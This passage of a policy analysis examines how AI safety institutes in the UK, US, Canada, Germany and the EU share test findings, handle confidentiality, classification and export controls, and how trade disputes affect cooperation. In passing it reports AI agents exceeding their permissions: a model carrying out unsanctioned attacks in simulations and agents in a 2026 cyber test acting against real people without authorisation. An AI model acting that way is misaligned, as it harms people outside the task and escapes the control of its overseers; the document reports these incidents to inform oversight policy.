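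The main obstacles to a levy are political. Governments would have to pass a law to impose one, whereas they can accept a donation by agreement. The US government opposes foreign regulation and would probably object to a British or Canadian levy that fell mostly on American companies. Several allies could introduce the same levy together, so that a company could not easily punish one of them by launching its products elsewhere. That would take years to negotiate and be much harder than signing another memorandum.

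A levy would also not secure access to models, since a developer could pay in full and still refuse to let anyone test its next one. The developer might even cooperate less, because paying would no longer earn it goodwill. Governments that want fully independent research would therefore also need a legal right to test models. The European Commission is working on part of this problem. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the Commission plans a blueprint for access to advanced AI, including what to do if a provider restricts or withdraws that access.

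## Who controls the results, and what happens when allies disagree?

A legal right to test a model would not determine who may see the results. A contract or law can prevent two governments from sharing a finding even when both want to, and the agreements between them remove few of these obstacles.

### Following one finding

Suppose the UK institute is testing an unreleased American model. The model finds a serious flaw in software that hospitals use in many countries and writes a working attack. The institute wants to tell its Canadian counterpart.

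The developer's confidentiality terms are the first obstacle. The institute has the model only because the company chose to provide it, and contracts for such access usually limit what testers can pass on. The UK institute's terms are not public, but in the 2024 US–UK memorandum, company contracts took priority over the governments' promise to share information. If the terms rule out sharing with other governments, the institute has to ask the company, which could refuse or take weeks to answer.

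British officials must also decide how secret the finding is. They would probably classify a working attack on hospitals as Secret, so only people with the right clearance could read it, and only on approved computer systems. A Canadian academic without clearance could not see it, even if her advice would be useful. If the finding draws on American intelligence, the UK also needs American consent to share it, because the country that supplies intelligence normally controls who else receives it.

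Export controls could stop partners from sharing part of a finding. The UK, US, Canada and most of their partners belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments control exports of tools for breaking into computers and the technology behind them. The rules exempt technical information exchanged to report or fix a flaw, so a warning should not need a licence, but a complete attack tool might. The US also applies its rules to foreigners who see controlled technology on American soil, so a visiting British tester could need a licence to see material that an American colleague already uses.

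Once the finding reaches Ottawa, a journalist could request it under Canada's Access to Information Act. Canadian officials must generally withhold information that another government gave them in confidence, unless that government agrees to its release. The UK's Freedom of Information Act protects Canadian information slightly less, because British officials must weigh the harm to foreign relations against the public interest. These laws can prevent sharing, because a government may not send a finding if it doubts its partner can keep it secret.

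The institute could avoid some of these problems by warning Canada and the software's maker about the flaw immediately, then negotiating with the developer over whether to share which model found it. They urgently need only the warning. That would protect the hospitals, but Canada would not learn that a new model can find such flaws, which it needs to know to prepare for the next flaw. Governments should therefore agree with developers, in contracts signed before testing starts, which findings they can share with which allies.

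### The Five Eyes route

When the UK and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026, they promised to improve information sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Cabinet Office did not name the channels. They probably include the national cyber agencies, since the same announcement mentions that the Five Eyes cyber security partnership warned organisations about AI-related cyber risks in June 2026. The UK institute already works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has a close Canadian counterpart. These agencies have secure networks, security-cleared staff and shared rules for handling secrets, so the AI institutes would not have to build their own.

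This route mainly solves the classification problem. It does not release the UK from a developer's confidentiality terms. It may also be of little use to the academics who do much of Canada's AI security research, because most of them probably lack the clearance to read the shared material.

Of the UK's seven partners in the bilateral agreements, only the US, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes. France, Germany, Norway and Singapore are outside the group, as are Japan and South Korea, which have agreements with the US. Countries outside the group can still exchange secrets under separate security agreements, and NATO members can use the alliance's channels. But the UK's published statements with Germany and Norway don't specify how to share secret findings, so officials might have to work that out during an emergency.

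Members can also lose access to shared intelligence. In July 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, signed an order barring American agencies from sharing information about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with any other country unless it was already public (CBS News, *Gabbard barred sharing intelligence on Russia-Ukraine negotiations with "Five Eyes" partners*).

In November 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly restricted military cooperation with Canada. The Pentagon said this did not affect defence intelligence, according to AFP's *Pentagon moves to restrict US-Canada defense ties amid strained relationship* (2026). However, an official from a Five Eyes country told the Washington Post that the US had shared less over the past year "across a number of platforms", according to Outlook India's *Trump Canada 51st State Threat*.

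Neither case involved AI research, but they suggest that the US could stop sharing information on a subject with its closest allies within days. The UK could still send Canada its own findings, as long as they contained no American intelligence. It might be hard to meet that condition if the finding concerned an American model that American agencies had also tested.

### Ownership and publication

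The agreements mostly leave ownership of joint work to ordinary law, which varies between countries. If a British and an American university jointly own a test program, British law normally requires both to agree before a company can use it. American law normally lets either university license it without asking the other, but requires them to share any profits. Work by US federal employees usually has no copyright in the US. Two institutes could therefore disagree about whether a developer may use a test they wrote together.

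The institutes can avoid most disputes over who owns software by releasing it under an open-source licence, as UK AISI did with Inspect. In 2026 it also released Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did, and optstop, which ends a test once the result is precise enough. Ownership matters more for private test questions, which lose their value if they leak, and for logs of a model's answers, which the developer may consider confidential. Before a joint test, the institutes should agree who keeps copies, who can reuse the questions and what each side must delete if the partnership ends.

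Each institute seems to decide for itself what to publish. In 2024 the UK withheld its biology results while the US published its own. Either institute can block a joint report by refusing to sign it, but it can't easily stop the other from publishing separate tests. In September 2026 the UK institute reported on its own that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI helps fund the Alignment Project, so this is good evidence that the institute will publish unwelcome findings about a backer.

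The institute has also disclosed a serious failure of its own. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. On 1 October the institute described new security measures and acknowledged that more work remained. It deserves credit for publishing this, but developers and allies now have reason to ask for better protection before they send it a dangerous model or a private test.

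Politicians can affect the timing of publication. Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish its November letter on the growing risks of AI, according to 10 Downing Street. The Greek news site enikos.gr, relaying a Politico article, reported that he had also requested the letter itself and wanted it to coincide with his appearance before a committee of MPs. The public learned more as a result, but a prime minister with this influence might also be able to delay a letter that came at an inconvenient time.

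### Can parliaments and auditors inspect the work?

The British government must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but it has no such duty for a memorandum of understanding. Since 2023, American law has required the State Department to report some important non-binding agreements to Congress, though it is unclear whether the agreements between AI institutes qualify. Congress could therefore be formally told more about a US–UK memorandum than Parliament is.

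MPs can still question ministers and officials, as they questioned Burnham about AI on 30 November. They could ask how many models the institutes had tested together or how many staff had moved, but without a published plan they would have nothing to compare the answers with.

An auditor would also struggle to work out what the partnerships cost. The UK's National Audit Office can examine whether the institute as a whole is good value, but the partnerships have no budget of their own. If three of the institute's roughly 100 technical staff worked full-time with Canada, their salaries would appear only in the general accounts, and the auditor would have to reconstruct the cost from calendars and interviews.

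Sending findings through intelligence channels makes scrutiny even harder, because ordinary parliamentary committees usually can't see the material. The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secrets, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, which don't include the AI institute. Canada's arrangement is more flexible because its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine national security work in any federal department. It could therefore examine how the Canadian institute's host ministry handled a secret finding. The UK could do something similar by extending the committee's remit to the institute's classified work.

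### Germany and the EU AI Office

Germany has less freedom than the UK to decide how its institute will deal with AI developers. When the two countries published their statement on 30 June 2026, the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that the cooperation reflected "the competences attributed to the EU AI Office by the EU AI regulation". In the version from the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, this reservation appears only in his comment below the joint text. Germany evidently wanted to state its position without asking the UK to endorse it.

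Under the EU's AI Act, only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can supervise companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model and fine a company that breaks the rules. The German institute can do research and test models with a developer's consent, but Germany cannot promise the UK that it will force a developer to provide access. Member states remain responsible for national security, so Germany's security agencies keep some freedom to act on a dangerous finding.

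EU law also affects what Germany can share. The Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement with them. The UK institute is not a regulator, and the UK–Germany statement contains no confidentiality terms. If the AI Office obtained a developer's test results and shared them with Germany, Germany would probably need another legal basis to send them to the UK. The same applies to France, which is also an EU member.

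The UK could get around some of this by working with the EU directly. At their November 2026 summit, the two sides agreed to launch a Digital Partnership that "could cover" AI security and safety, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*. They also planned to cooperate on export controls. The wording on AI is weak, but the two sides have good reason to work together because the EU has legal powers that the UK lacks and the UK has testers that other countries want to learn from. The EU already has an arrangement with Singapore, so it can evidently make such agreements with non-members.

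### The US–UK partnership and the trade dispute

The 2024 memorandum between the US and UK dealt only with AI safety. The Trump administration later renamed the US centre, and on 18 September 2025 President Donald Trump and the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed the much broader Technology Prosperity Deal. It covers the institutes' work as well as nuclear energy and quantum technology.

According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes. The full text, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, keeps testing but makes it serve a shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes would work towards best practices in measurement and standards, try to understand the most advanced models better,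 and exchange staff.

Like the later memorandum with Japan, this one is non-binding, commits no money and has a notice period of 180 days. Unusually, it takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a trade deal the two countries agreed in May 2025. The UK therefore accepted in writing that cooperation between two AI institutes could depend on trade negotiations.

The US used this condition to pause the deal within three months. Officials confirmed the suspension on 15 December 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, then said publicly that the UK had to make "substantial progress" on trade first, as TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reports. The disagreements were about subjects such as food standards, online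 safety rules and a British tax on technology companies, and none involved testing AI models.

The two governments cautiously restarted talks in February 2026, according to a Financial Times story that Reuters could not verify. Reuters' *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* describes discussions on nuclear power and fusion. *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the same story by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, adds that the AI and quantum parts of the deal were not moving forward. The agency is a weak source on US-UK relations, but the rest of its summary matches Reuters'.

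The deal had only partly revived by late October, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. The two governments still disagreed over Britain's digital services tax, which takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. In August, the Trump administration warned that its threat of 100% tariffs was "not a bluff", and the UK signalled that it might reconsider the tax, according to Ventura (2026) in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. There is no clear public sign that the AI part of the deal has resumed.

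The pause did not cancel the 2024 memorandum. The later deal states that it does not alter existing agreements, so the institutes could keep working under the memorandum. They lost the political backing and staff exchanges promised in the later deal, but they could still run tests together without either.

#### Did the technical work continue?

Cooperation continued at least until July 2026. In February of that year, the international network of institutes published a list of key practices and open questions for testing AI, which both the UK institute and NIST publicised. On 23 July, seven months after the pause, the British and American bodies published their joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

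The work may have become narrower, however. The UK institute's publications list includes two joint evaluations with the US in 2024, none in 2025 and one in 2026. The two bodies also worked on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025, so this count leaves out some cooperation. In 2024 they tested American models before release, but in 2026 they tested a Chinese model that anyone would soon be able to download. Both governments want to know what Chinese models can do, and neither needed an American company's permission to test this one. A joint report on a dangerous American model would be much better evidence that the partnership can survive political disagreements.

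The US centre has also published less than before, though after its latest change of name it issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ABC News report that the centre had stopped publishing research, because guidance is different from test results.

### Burnham's compact and Trump's guardrails

In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two months later, Burnham told MPs that the world was close to a point where AI could cause significant harm, according to the Associated Press. His proposed G20 agreement, the "Manchester compact", has four principles: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI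 should benefit the public.

The two governments' domestic policies are closer than this contrast suggests. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes a White House group with 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. It also mentions American companies' voluntary commitments to test their models internally and allow independent audits, which are similar to part of Burnham's plan. The main disagreement is over whether other governments should have a say in what American companies do.

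That disagreement could soon affect the institutes' technical work. The UK institute is preparing new international standards for the G20. NIST says the US centre's duties include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of such standards. The two bodies once planned a shared approach to testing, but they may now compete to write the approach that other countries adopt.

British officials seem to expect American resistance. According to enikos.gr, some of them want to start with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves and leave a formal agreement until later, because the US, China or both would probably oppose it. Burnham hopes the G20 will sign the compact in November 2027, though he told MPs that date would be too late to agree on safeguards.

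American officials could still share test methods with the UK while rejecting the compact. It would be harder for them to share a finding that strengthened Burnham's argument, such as proof that an American model could evade human control. Because the US centre also has to resist foreign regulation, its staff would have a reason to delay sending the UK that finding, even though it is the kind an ally most needs.

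### Can allies bargain with American companies?

The UK depends on American companies for nearly all the closed models its institute tests. Its public supercomputers also rely on American chips. The Technology Prosperity Deal came with £31 billion of planned investment from companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, mostly for AI infrastructure, although Kirkwood reports that some of these pledges have since collapsed.

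Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* questions whether the UK gave up too much independence for investment. BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* argues that the UK needed the deal to look attractive to investors after Brexit, while the US saw the UK as one partner among many. The UK has behaved as if it were the weaker side. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that days before Burnham took office, British diplomats tried to reassure American officials that he wouldn't target US technology firms.

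The usual reply is that several institutes could get better terms together than one could alone. Suppose a developer spends £3 million on staff time and computing to support a government test of a new model, and each government's approval is worth £1 million to the company because it reassures customers in that country. The developer would lose £2 million by cooperating with one government, and £10 million by cooperating with five that each insisted on a separate test. But if all five accepted the same test, it would spend £3 million and receive approvals worth £5 million.

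In this example, a company has a reason to cooperate once four or more institutes accept one another's results. The institutes would have to trust each other's methods, which is a good argument for the technical exchanges in the agreements. Some political support already exists. In September 2026, the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought together like-minded ministers to discuss AI safety, and Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international call for control of the most advanced models.

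A group like this would be easy to divide. The UK has the best access to unreleased models, so it has the most to lose from joining a group that might refuse a company's terms. A developer could offer early access to the UK alone. If British ministers accepted, the group would lose its most experienced testers.

The example also leaves out the US government. If the White House insists on testing every new model first, a developer may be unable to give allies early access even if it wants to. The allies would then have to bargain with the US government, and approval from five institutes would matter less than what their governments could offer or withhold. The EU's large market and legal powers would help, so a group that combined them with British testing experience would be much stronger than one that relied only on memoranda.

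### What would a stronger agreement contain?

A stronger agreement would first set a budget. If the UK and Canada each contributed £3 million a year, the British share would be 5% of the UK institute's planned budget. At £150,000 per researcher, including computing and travel, the combined £6 million would support a joint team of 40. Ministers could still cut the money, but they would have to do so openly, and auditors could check what it had bought.

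The publication rules should treat urgent warnings and ordinary results separately. Each institute's contracts with developers should let it warn named allies about an immediate danger without seeking further permission. For other findings, a developer could have 30 days to correct mistakes and point out details that would help attackers, but it could not block publication. A government could still keep a finding secret for security reasons, but it should publish how many findings it withheld each year so that outsiders could at least see whether the number was growing.

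Developers might refuse these terms, and a government without a legal right to test models could end up with less access than it has now. The rule on urgent warnings is probably the easiest to negotiate, since a company would find it hard to justify leaving an ally's hospitals exposed. Governments could ask for that first and add the wider publication rules later.

Exit terms should protect work that has already started. The Technology Prosperity Deal requires only 180 days' notice, so a government that gave notice just after a one-year study began could stop supporting it halfway through. A year's notice, or a promise to finish current projects, would prevent this. The partners should also keep each other's secrets after they separate, and they should leave out any condition that ties the research to trade. A government could still pause the work during a trade dispute, but it would have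 to justify doing so rather than cite a clause its partner had signed.

The agreement also needs a review on a fixed date. The US and UK promised yearly discussions of their technology deal, but the first is due within a year of the deal taking effect, so the trade dispute can delay the review by delaying the deal. A better agreement would name the month and have auditors from both countries examine the work. The auditors could give both legislatures a public report and send the classified details to people cleared to read them. The review should go ahead even if the partners have done nothing together, because that is when legislatures would most need to know.
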